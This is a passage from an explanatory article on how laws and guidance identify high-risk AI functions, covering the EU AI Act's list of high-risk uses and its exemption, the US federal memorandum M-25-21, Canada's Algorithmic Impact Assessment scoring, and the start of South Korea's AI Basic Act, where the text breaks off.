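# High-risk AI functions: how they are identified and which safeguards apply

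## What is a high-risk AI function?

A high-risk AI function is a task that an AI system performs in a particular setting, where failure or misuse could seriously harm people's safety, rights or livelihood. Examples include ranking job applicants, proposing a drug dose, steering a vehicle and deleting records from a company's database. Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies require extra technical or organisational safeguards for such functions to prevent, detect, limit or repair harm. They require few or none for tasks such as correcting spelling or sorting holiday photographs.

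The duties fall mainly on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. A software firm that sells a tool for ranking CVs is a provider, and a supermarket chain that hires with the tool is a deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring model for its own loans is both. These meanings follow the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024.

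Sorting technology by risk is older than AI. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) traces the concept in EU law to rules on environmental, health and safety hazards, where the precautionary principle let authorities act before the science was certain. Lawmakers later extended it to new technologies and began to use risk to decide how strict a company's duties should be, as well as to justify regulating at all. EU data-protection law then described risks to people's rights in terms of likelihood and severity. The AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) combines these approaches. Its high-risk category covers AI in products already under safety law, such as toys, cars and medical devices, and stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, that mainly threaten fundamental rights.

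### One model, three functions

The same flaw in an AI model can do far more harm in one use than in another. Suppose a company uses one large language model to summarise meetings, rank job applicants, and write and run commands on the customer database, and in each role the model sometimes overlooks a detail. If a summary gets a deadline wrong, somebody who was in the meeting will probably notice. If the model misses two years of relevant experience on a CV, the candidate drops from fifth place to fortieth, the recruiter phones only the top ten, and neither of them learns what happened. If the model leaves out the condition that restricts a delete command to closed accounts, the command deletes the open ones too.

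This is why most rules attach to functions. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026), which places engineers' uses of language models on a grid of autonomy against impact, treats risk as arising from the context of use and the depth of integration. Similarly, the White House budget office's memorandum to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), applies the AI requirements only to functionality that relies on AI, not to the rest of the information system. A benefits agency that adds an AI fraud score to its old case-management software must apply the AI safeguards to the score, while ordinary rules still cover the rest of the software.

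Whether a tool is high-risk can depend on how much of a task it performs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two versions of a tool that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the tool merely turns them into text, the Commission would exempt it. If the tool itself determines which qualifications the job needs, or also judges CVs against its own description, the Commission would class it as high-risk, because those qualifications influence who can succeed. Where several components, or several linked steps by an AI agent, jointly influence a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them together. A company that buys a model as a meeting assistant and then uses it to rank applicants could take on a provider's duties, according to the Commission.

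Classifying AI by function has a drawback. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) repeats the criticism that the AI Act's categories, because they depend on intended use, may settle in advance how competing rights and interests weigh against each other, with little room to adjust as circumstances change. For example, one employer may use AI to rank twenty applicants and interview them all anyway, while another uses it to rank fifty thousand and interviews thirty. The function is the same in both cases, so an assessor has to look at the risk itself to distinguish them.

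### Probability, severity and what an average hides

Risk is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The AI Act uses this definition, and the awkward word in it is "combined". The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives what statisticians call expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a harmful event, P(E) is its probability, s(E) is its severity, and Σ means adding up the products for all possible events. The result is an average, and some invented figures for the company show what this average leaves out.

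| | Meeting summary | Database command |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Wrong deadline | Customer data lost |
| Probability per use | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cost of one error | €2 | €100,000 |
| Average cost per use | €0.10 | €0.10 |
| Average cost over 100,000 uses | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Chance of no error in 100,000 uses | Practically zero | About 90% |

Measured by average loss, the two functions are equally risky. For the summaries, €10,000 is also a good forecast, because roughly 5,000 small errors will occur and their total cost will almost certainly be within a few hundred euros of that sum. For the database, a loss of €10,000 cannot happen. Most likely nothing goes wrong, but if something does, the company loses at least €100,000, perhaps more than it can survive. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk. An extremely severe harm can fall into the lowest risk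 class if it is improbable enough.

The probability also depends on what one counts. One in a million is the chance per command. Over 100,000 commands, perhaps a year's work, it becomes about one in ten. If fifty companies run the same assistant at that rate and the errors occur independently, the chance that at least one company loses its data within the year is above 99%. All three figures are correct, but a deployer will naturally look at its own year, while a provider should look at all fifty companies. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", where a company picks whichever interpretation suits it. A company could do this crudely by collecting very little data and counting only observed harms, which would put the probability of any unobserved harm at zero. A more cautious tester would use an upper bound. After 10,000 commands without a wrongful deletion, the true rate could still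 be about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, three hundred times the figure in the table.

Severity is even harder to quantify. Unlike lost data, a stalled career or a loss of privacy has no obvious price. Courts do sometimes set a sum. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred. But in its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money.

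Assessors can rank harms by severity instead of assigning them a monetary value. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses four grades. The highest covers death and permanent total disability. The second covers consequential errors that affect many people, the third covers the same errors when they affect a few people, and the lowest covers errors that cause no long-term harm. The assessor then combines the grade with how often the hazard occurs.

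A regulator with limited staff can also set a threshold for how severe a harm would be and estimate probability only for harms above it. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly works this way, which would explain why its list of high-risk uses names kinds of decision but gives no error rates. This approach identifies the lost database as a risk, but it works less well for harms that are tiny each time and add up, such as the effect of thousands of social media posts on one user's mental health.

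### The factors that recur in classification

Besides severity and probability, five factors recur in laws and guidance: how many people an error affects, whether anyone can undo it, how much the output determines the outcome, how much the system does without human involvement, and whether the affected person can notice the error and contest it. All five have a counterpart in *Article 7* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which sets out what the Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list.

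The Commission must consider how intense the harm is, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall disproportionately on one group. The number of people matters because a prejudiced ranking tool harms applicants at every employer that uses it, while a recruiter with the same prejudice harms only the applicants that recruiter reviews.

Deleting a database table may be easier to reverse than a hiring decision. The company can restore the table from last night's backup, if one exists, but it cannot easily give an applicant a job that somebody else has already started. Under Article 7, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, even if a technical fix is available.

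An AI system's influence on a decision is different from its autonomy. A ranking tool may be unable to act on its own and still determine who gets an interview. The European Commission treats such a tool as high-risk even where recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. It exempts a tool that automatically schedules interviews and sends reminders, because scheduling doesn't affect who gets the job. Vought sets the US threshold at output that serves as a "principal basis" for a significant decision or action, whether or not a person oversees it. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) likewise considers an output's influence together with the consequences of a wrong decision.

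Autonomy also increases risk because an error can spread further before anyone notices it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. A database assistant that only answers questions is at level 0, and one that runs a command after a person confirms it is at level 1. At level 2, the assistant carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints, and at level 3 it works for long periods with delegated authority. A system at level 4 can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment.

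The last factor concerns the person affected. Vought counts a risk even when it is not apparent that a decision was made, such as when an AI application silently declines to act. For example, a person whom job advertising software never shows a vacancy has no rejection letter to dispute. Article 7 also considers whether people can realistically opt out, whether they are in a weak position relative to the deployer, and whether existing law offers them effective redress other than a claim for damages. It weighs the system's likely benefits too. As Gasiola and colleagues observed in August 2026, the Commission has published no method for calculating a risk level from these factors, so much depends on judgement.

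### Uses, actions and capabilities

Rule-makers apply these judgements to a use, a single action, or a model's capability. A rule about a use covers a whole activity, such as selecting staff. It usually starts from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

A rule about an action covers one step by an AI agent, an AI system with tools that let it run code, send messages or move money. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), gives updating a customer database and making a payment as examples. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) mentions an agent that books a medical appointment for the wrong date and harms the patient's health as a result.

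A risk can be apparent in an AI system's overall use but not in its individual actions, or the reverse. When a model ranks job applicants, each action just puts a number beside a name, but the activity as a whole can shut people out of work. When an agent maintains a customer database, the use is unremarkable and nearly every command is harmless, but one delete command can ruin the business. The nature of each action therefore matters a great deal for agents, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tells organisations to consider the scope of the actions an agent can take, whether they are reversible, and how autonomous the agent is. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* lists further factors from IMDA's framework, including access to sensitive data and the complexity of the task.

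Capability rules cover cases that the other two kinds of rule miss. A general-purpose model has no single function to classify, and a person who wants help with a biological weapon will not declare an intended purpose. The AI Act therefore ties what it calls systemic risk to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But capability is only part of the danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would put one system in a stricter tier than an equally capable one if the first acts with more autonomy or works in a field such as aviation or infrastructure control.

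### Five kinds of safeguard

Safeguards differ in when they act. Limits on access come first. For example, the company gives the database assistant an account that can read records but not delete them. IMDA recommends restricting an agent's tools and external systems at the planning stage. A check before an action pauses that step until it is cleared. For instance, a database administrator might have to confirm any command that would change more than a hundred records. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* describes such checkpoints, where a human must approve the agent's next action.

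Monitoring means checking the system while it is in use. The personnel department might compare each month how often the ranking tool shortlists men and women with similar experience. Recovery contains or undoes the damage, as when the company restores its customer table from a backup. Appeal lets the affected person challenge the result. A rejected applicant, for example, could ask a recruiter to read the application again. For high-impact uses, Vought requires federal agencies to monitor performance, to build in a fail-safe where practicable, and to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

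Access limits and prior checks mostly lower the probability of harm, recovery lowers its severity, and monitoring shortens the time a fault does damage. How much each one helps depends on the function. A read-only account prevents the deletion of the customer table, but a ranking tool can do harm with read access alone. A backup also protects the table but doesn't help the rejected applicant, who is better served by an appeal if they suspect an error. When a failure can kill or injure someone, recovery and appeal come too late for the victim, so protection depends mostly on safeguards that act beforehand. Engineers grade these safeguards by how often they are allowed to fail.

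## How does EU law decide which uses are high-risk?

Under the EU's AI Act, most of these safeguards are compulsory only for high-risk AI systems, and the provider must determine whether its system is high-risk before selling it or putting it to use. Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category. The product route covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Amendments of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude components that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

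Under the other route, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, unless it qualifies for an exemption in Article 6(3). The rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

The Commission was due to publish guidelines explaining the classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, as the law firm Arendt notes. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. A week later another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), still described the text as a draft. The final version had apparently not been published by late November. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), an account of the member states' discussions on 18 November, covers several strands of work on the Act but does not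 mention it. Until the final version appears, the draft is the fullest account of how the Commission reads the law. The final guidelines will not be binding either, as the European Commission acknowledges, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Eight areas and 25 uses

Annex III groups the listed uses into eight areas. They come to 25 if the entry on infrastructure counts as one.

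| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; categorising them by sensitive or protected attributes; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admission or assigning people to institutions; evaluating learning outcomes; assessing the right level of education; detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
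| Employment | Recruiting or selecting people; managing working relationships, including promotion and dismissal |
| Essential services | Deciding eligibility for public benefits; scoring creditworthiness; assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance; classifying emergency calls and prioritising the response |
| Law enforcement | Assessing who may become a victim of crime; polygraphs; evaluating the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend; profiling people in criminal investigations |
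| Migration, asylum and border control | Polygraphs; assessing risks from people who want to enter or stay; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people, other than by checking travel documents |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges or dispute-resolution bodies; influencing the outcome of an election or referendum |

The list is exhaustive, and most AI used in the eight areas is not on it. The European Commission gives many examples of where the boundaries lie. The entry on remote biometric identification covers police software that matches a fugitive's way of walking against stored profiles. It does not cover software that searches camera footage for a red scarf or a number plate, because that software uses no biometric data. The entry also excludes systems that only verify who someone is, such as an automated border gate that compares a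 traveller's face with the photograph in their own passport. If the same system also checks the face against a criminal database, it identifies people remotely and becomes high-risk.

Some entries cover only assessments of natural persons (human beings, not companies), so a tool that scores private borrowers is on the list, but one that scores a company's credit from its balance sheet is not. Other entries depend on who the deployer acts for. When an accounting firm searches for money laundering to meet its own legal obligation, it acts on its own behalf, and the Commission would not count its software as law enforcement. If the police asked the firm to support a particular investigation, the firm would be acting for them.

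Listing a use as high-risk does not make it lawful. Data-protection law or national law may still forbid it, and the Act bans some closely related practices.

### How a provider defines the purpose

A listed use counts only if it is part of the system's intended purpose, so the classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the system. A system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. A customer's foreseeable misuse doesn't count, because the Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose.

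A provider could therefore try to avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product vaguely, or by forbidding hiring decisions in its terms of service while leaving customers to rank applicants anyway. The European Commission tries to prevent this in the draft. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for many kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer alone would not be enough. If the terms of an office assistant rule out recruitment but the sales video shows it picking the best five CVs out of two hundred, the Commission would go by the overall presentation and class the assistant as high-risk.

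This is probably the most consequential passage in the draft for providers of general-purpose systems. Almost any capable language model can rank CVs, grade essays or assess a benefit claim, so a company that advertises an assistant "for everything" could have a high-risk system in several areas at once. The company could object that the Act bases intended purpose on the use the provider specifies, while the Commission infers it partly from what the provider failed to exclude. That objection has some merit, and the Court may eventually have to rule on it.

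A clear and consistent exclusion can also relieve the provider of a duty to help customers who turn the system to a high-risk use. Such a customer takes on a provider's duties, and the original provider must normally cooperate and hand over technical information. Under the amended Article 25 in the Future of Life Institute's text, the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that the system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The customer must then meet a provider's obligations with much less help.

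Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification because, according to the European Commission, it does not change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status, so it can't be a way to avoid that status. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence of what the system does. For example, if a person does all the assessing and the software just puts documents in order, that helps the provider show that the task is procedural.

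Dividing a system into harmless-looking parts does not avoid high-risk classification either. The Commission counts linked components, or an agent's linked steps, as one system, and this overrides exemptions that the parts would have had separately. A component that extracts qualifications from a CV might be exempt by itself, but not if another component uses that data for ranking. A function stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence an individual case.

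### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some systems for a listed use have little effect on people. Article 6(3) lets a provider take such a system out of the high-risk category if it meets at least one of four conditions and does not profile people. This exemption applies only to the Annex III list, not to the product route.

According to the European Commission, a system that meets one of the conditions may be exempt even though some risks remain, so the provider does not have to show separately that the remaining risk is small. But a provider cannot claim the exemption just because its tests found no harm. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the Act's underlying requirement that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

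The exemption for a **narrow procedural task** covers work such as converting unstructured data into a fixed format, filing documents by type and finding duplicates. In the Commission's example of a visa office, software may scan each file, turn it into searchable text, place it in folders such as "identity documents" and mark exact copies. Flagging an incomplete form so that the office can return it to the applicant could also qualify. The software would lose the exemption if it labelled documents as more or less useful, hid some of them, or suggested what the official should do next.

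**Improving completed human work.** The system may only refine the result of an activity that a person has already completed. For example, it could make the wording of a decision clearer or point out a contradiction in it. The Commission stresses that improving a result is different from reviewing it, so software that checks an official's decision and proposes a substantially different one does not qualify. An improvement must not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the person affected.

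**Detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions.** A school might use software to check whether a teacher has begun marking more harshly. This condition allows the system a more substantial role, because its findings can lead people to reopen a decision. But the original assessment must be complete, and the system may only compare it with earlier ones. It must not derive criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new result. Before the comparison can affect the decision, a person must properly review the case, including the material behind the original assessment and the software's finding. The system must explain any discrepancy it flags so that the person can do this.

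A **preparatory task** takes place before the assessment begins, whereas a narrow procedural task can also occur during it. Typical examples are indexing, searching and linking files. The Commission would also accept a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legislation and internal guidance, because the tool gives general information and does not evaluate the claim. A tool that recommends refusing the claim would be too close to the decision to count as preparatory.

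A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, even if it meets one or more of the conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data-protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement or prediction. A customs office that scores a shipping container by its route and contents is not profiling either, because it is assessing goods.

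Profiling rules out the exemption even when the person profiled is not the one the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software to detect when recruiters depart from the company's usual hiring pattern. That could fall under the third condition, but the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so the provider cannot use the exemption even though it did not intend to profile applicants.

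A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service. The document should describe the intended purpose, identify the listed use, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and, on request, show the assessment to a market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products against the Act). The high-risk duties then apply to neither the provider nor the deployer.

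### Sorting CVs, then scoring them

Suppose a supermarket chain hiring for thirty different jobs buys a tool that reads each applicant's CV and covering letter and files them under the job the applicant wants. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use, but that description is too general to settle whether this tool is high-risk.

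The provider first has to establish whether the tool is an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. A script that files forms by reference number infers nothing and is probably ordinary software. This tool has to interpret sentences such as "I'd be happy on the tills at weekends", so it is an AI system. It isn't part of a regulated product, but recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the entry expressly mentions analysing and filtering job applications. The tool is therefore high-risk unless the provider can rely on the exemption.

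The tool processes personal data automatically, but it does not profile applicants, because it records what they asked for without evaluating them. The task also looks like a narrow procedural one. The closest example in the draft is software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, which the European Commission would exempt. The filing may also count as preparatory, because it happens before any recruiter assesses an application. The other two conditions don't fit, since no one has yet completed any work or taken any decision, but the tool needs to meet only one condition.

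The provider still has to check what happens to the folders. If recruiters read the applications in them, the tool is exempt, and the provider documents its reasoning and registers the system. If the folders go straight into the same supplier's ranking software, the Commission would assess the two together and the tool would lose its exemption.

An exempt tool can still cause harm. If it files a lorry driver's application under "cashier", the driver may never hear from the chain or learn why. The draft allows some risk of this kind to remain, and the Act's high-risk duties, such as human oversight, would not apply to the tool.

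Now the provider adds a score from 0 to 100 for how well each applicant suits the job. The tool is still an AI system used for recruitment, but it now predicts how somebody will perform at work, which is profiling. Profiling alone rules out the exemption. The tool also meets none of the four conditions. Scoring involves a value judgement, so the task is no longer narrowly procedural, and it evaluates the applicant, so it is more than preparation. There is still no finished human work to improve or past decision to compare.

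A much smaller change could have the same result. Some applicants send a CV without naming a job. If the tool files those applications under the job that seems to suit each person's experience, it is assessing what they can do. The provider would then probably lose the exemption, even though the folders look the same to the recruiter.

### How consistently can people apply the test?

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 company systems under the draft Act. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. These results are dated, because lawmakers had not settled the final text and providers had no official examples to follow. The figures also measure one team's uncertainty, not how often independent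 assessors would disagree about the same system.

The draft guidelines should settle many such cases, but some tools remain hard to classify under their general principles. One example is a filter that hides every application for a lorry-driving job if the CV mentions no lorry licence. It could be exempt because it checks a single fact and gives no score, and the European Commission accepts that a simple classification by a personal characteristic need not be profiling. However, the Commission would exempt the visa software only if it did not filter out or hide documents. The argument against exemption seems stronger, because the filter determines whose application a recruiter sees. A driver who has the licence but forgot to mention it would be rejected by default. The exemption would be much easier to defend if the tool instead sent the form back with a request to fill in the blank field.

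Two competent providers could easily reach different answers about that filter, each with a plausible document to support its view. A useful test of the guidelines would have several assessors independently judge the same system descriptions and measure how often they agree.

### Providers as judges of their own systems

One criticism is that the company with the most to gain from an exemption decides whether it applies. An exempt provider avoids the cost of compliance and can offer a product that places no high-risk duties on its customers either. A provider that is unsure whether its system qualifies therefore has a commercial reason to decide that it does.

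Registration is the main check on a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. The provider has to register the claim under its own name, and the European Commission encourages deployers to look the system up before they buy it. The supermarket chain could look up the CV tool and ask why a product with a "candidate fit" score is registered as a procedural aid. Market surveillance authorities can also examine a system's classification, order the provider to comply, and impose penalties if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. They can apply the Commission's narrow reading of the four conditions, though a company could challenge that reading in court.

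These replies work better against providers that claim the exemption on weak grounds than against those that never claim it. The duty to register an exempt system applies to a provider that accepts its system has a listed use. A provider that calls its scoring tool a "talent insights dashboard", and concludes that the tool has nothing to do with recruitment, claims no exemption and so does not register it. An authority would have to find the tool some other way, for example through a complaint from an applicant, who may not know that it exists.

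Similar doubts about self-assessment have arisen over the most advanced AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society and other organisations wrote to EU leaders in November 2026. They said that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The letter was about frontier models, but an authority that wants to check whether a CV tool only files applications also needs access to the tool and people who can test it.

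### Harms outside the list

Providers can look up their use in a fixed list, but the list may omit serious risks. The database assistant from the earlier example could delete all of a company's customer records, but in an ordinary business that use falls under none of the eight areas. Neither does a companion chatbot that deepens a lonely teenager's distress. Even if the chatbot infers the user's mood from typed messages, the entry on emotion recognition would not apply, because the European Commission does not regard the content of typed text as biometric data. Other parts of the Act might still cover the chatbot, such as the ban on harmful manipulation.

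According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must review the list once a year. The Act allows it to add uses without new legislation and to add to or modify the conditions for the exemption. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) states that a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and carry a risk at least equivalent to that of the uses already listed, so novelty or public concern is not enough. To remove a use, the Commission must show both that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

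That May 2026 report was the first annual review. The Commission consulted member states and the public and analysed databases of AI incidents. Many member states saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally considered it too early, since the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the guidelines were still to come. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the list is complete. Experience with the listed uses will show whether those entries work, but it may not reveal harms in areas the list omits.

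The power to add uses could cover a new way of monitoring employees, for example, because employment is already one of the areas. It could not cover companion chatbots as such, because the EU would have to amend the Act itself to create an area for them. The Commission does not have to report on the need for new areas until 2 August 2028. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups, discussed companion chatbots in November 2026 as a possible subject for its future work.

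## How do other governments decide?

The EU starts with a list of uses and then exempts systems that have little effect on the decision. The US federal government, Canada, South Korea and the state of Colorado also consider what a system helps to decide, but their criteria differ. The US federal and Canadian rules apply to the government's own use of AI, so they would not cover a supermarket chain's hiring tool. The South Korean and Colorado laws apply to private companies.

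### US federal agencies: who or what justifies the decision?

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 classifies AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding ..." on certain interests. These fall into six groups: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; and strategic assets, such as classified information. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

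The memorandum also gives agencies a list of 15 categories of purpose for which AI is presumed to be high-impact. Many resemble entries in the EU's Annex III, such as assessing visa applicants, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who receives benefits. Those with no counterpart there include robot movements that could seriously injure someone, the design of equipment that would endanger people if it failed, limits on the reach of protected speech, and translation where the response is legally binding.

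A use that is not on the list is still high-impact if it meets the definition. Listed uses are presumed to be high-impact. To rebut that presumption, an agency official must determine that the use doesn't meet the definition and document this in writing for the agency's Chief AI Officer. That officer can revisit the determination at any time, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it with the justification.

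With a waiver, unlike a rebuttal, the use remains high-impact, but the Chief AI Officer excuses the agency from a particular safeguard. The officer must first find that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

As in the EU, human oversight does not remove a use from the category. But what the person actually does can affect whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from August 2026, the director of the federal personnel office argues that an output in recruitment is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision (Kupor, 2026). A signature alone is not enough, and if officials in practice approve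 whatever the tool produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

Scoring job applicants is presumed to be high-impact. Kupor would accept a rebuttal if the agency can trace each score to the applicant's own answers and to its crediting plan, the guide that sets out which experience earns points. An official must also be able to check how the tool arrived at the score, and must justify the result from the application itself. For example, if the plan awards ten points for two years of payroll work and the tool awards them because of a job listed on the CV, an official can quickly check the score. If a model instead gives the applicant 81 out of 100 for "overall fit" and cannot show where the number came from, an official cannot check it. Kupor would treat that use as high-impact even if an official certified every score.

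This distinction makes sense in principle but is hard to enforce. Kupor's condition is that the official would reach the same result from the source documents, and nobody can observe whether that is true once the official has seen the score. An agency could test it by having officials judge a sample of applications before they see the scores, then counting how often their judgments and the scores disagree.

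Another difficulty is that the tool saves officials little work if they read every application in full. If an agency receives 5,000 applications and officials read only the fifty with the highest scores, they reject the other 4,950 people on the score alone. Kupor urges particular care with adverse recommendations, but the memo is also meant to speed up adoption, and it includes model wording that an agency can adapt for its rebuttal. Agencies remain responsible for their own determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the two documents conflict.

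### Canada: points and levels

Canada's federal government grades systems on a four-level scale instead of placing them inside or outside one category. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that this includes a system that only gives an officer a summary or score, even if the officer makes the final decision. The directive also covers some software that follows rules written by people, whereas M-25-21 does not count such software as AI.

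A tool that screens CVs and picks candidates for interview is therefore in scope, but a program that checks that applicants have filled in every mandatory field is not, because that task requires no judgement.

Before putting a system into use, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk. The table gives the maximum score for each area, with sample questions paraphrased from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

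| Area | Sample question | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Is the project under intense public scrutiny? | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who developed the system? | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Is the process hard to explain? | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Does it concern employment, health or another listed field? | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Can anyone reverse the effects, and how long could they last? | 20 | 52 |
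| Data | Does the system use personal information? | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as whether the department has consulted its lawyers, checked its data and set up a way to challenge decisions. If the department earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more), it deducts 15% from its risk score. It then expresses the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything higher is Level IV (very high).

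Canada's immigration department used this version for a system that handles applications from foreign students who want to extend their study permits. The system can find a routine applicant eligible, but it never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. It passes every other file to an officer, and officers check all applicants for security and criminality before making the final decision. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) gives the scores as 58 for risk and 69 for mitigation. The calculation is:

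Mitigation: 69 ÷ 77 = 90%, so the deduction applies

Risk after deduction: 58 × 0.85 = 49.3

Share of the maximum: 49.3 ÷ 169 = 29%, which is Level II

The deduction did not change the level here, since the score without it, 58 points, would have been 34%. It did change the level for Knockri, a hiring tool that scores candidates' recorded answers to interview questions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's personnel division assessed Knockri with an older version of the questionnaire. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* record 33 points for risk and 37 for mitigation. An earlier edition of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximums at the time as 126 and 46.

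Without the deduction, Knockri would have scored 26%, the bottom of Level II. But its 37 mitigation points were the minimum needed to pass the 80% mark, so its score fell to 28 points, or 22%, which put the tool in Level I. At that level, the division needed no outside expert review, and the rules allowed decisions without direct human involvement. The division still planned to review all candidates whatever their scores, and to offer an in-person assessment to anyone who preferred one.

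The level determines the safeguards. For instance, the version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* before the June 2025 amendments required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but not at the two lower levels. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* notes that the government added more detailed questions to the assessment alongside those amendments.

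An advantage of the Canadian method is that outsiders can follow it. Departments must publish their results, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can redo the arithmetic and dispute a particular answer. Departments must also repeat the assessment before launch to confirm that it still describes the system as built. After launch, they must review it regularly.

Adding up points, however, can hide a very serious harm in one area. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact but no points elsewhere would have 60 points, which is only 36%, or Level II. No real system is likely to have exactly that profile, but the example shows how much the level depends on matters such as where the data came from. A more practical problem is that a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions,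 because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions it keeps the risk score low, so a department that knows little about its system can end up with a lower level than one that has investigated it thoroughly.

### South Korea: listed areas and a ruling on request

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a list with a general test. AI is high-impact only if it operates in one of the areas the Act lists and may significantly affect, or endanger, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. An energy company's chatbot for billing questions operates in a listed area but is unlikely to endanger anyone, so it would probably not qualify.

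The Act names ten areas:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- the provision of health care
- medical devices
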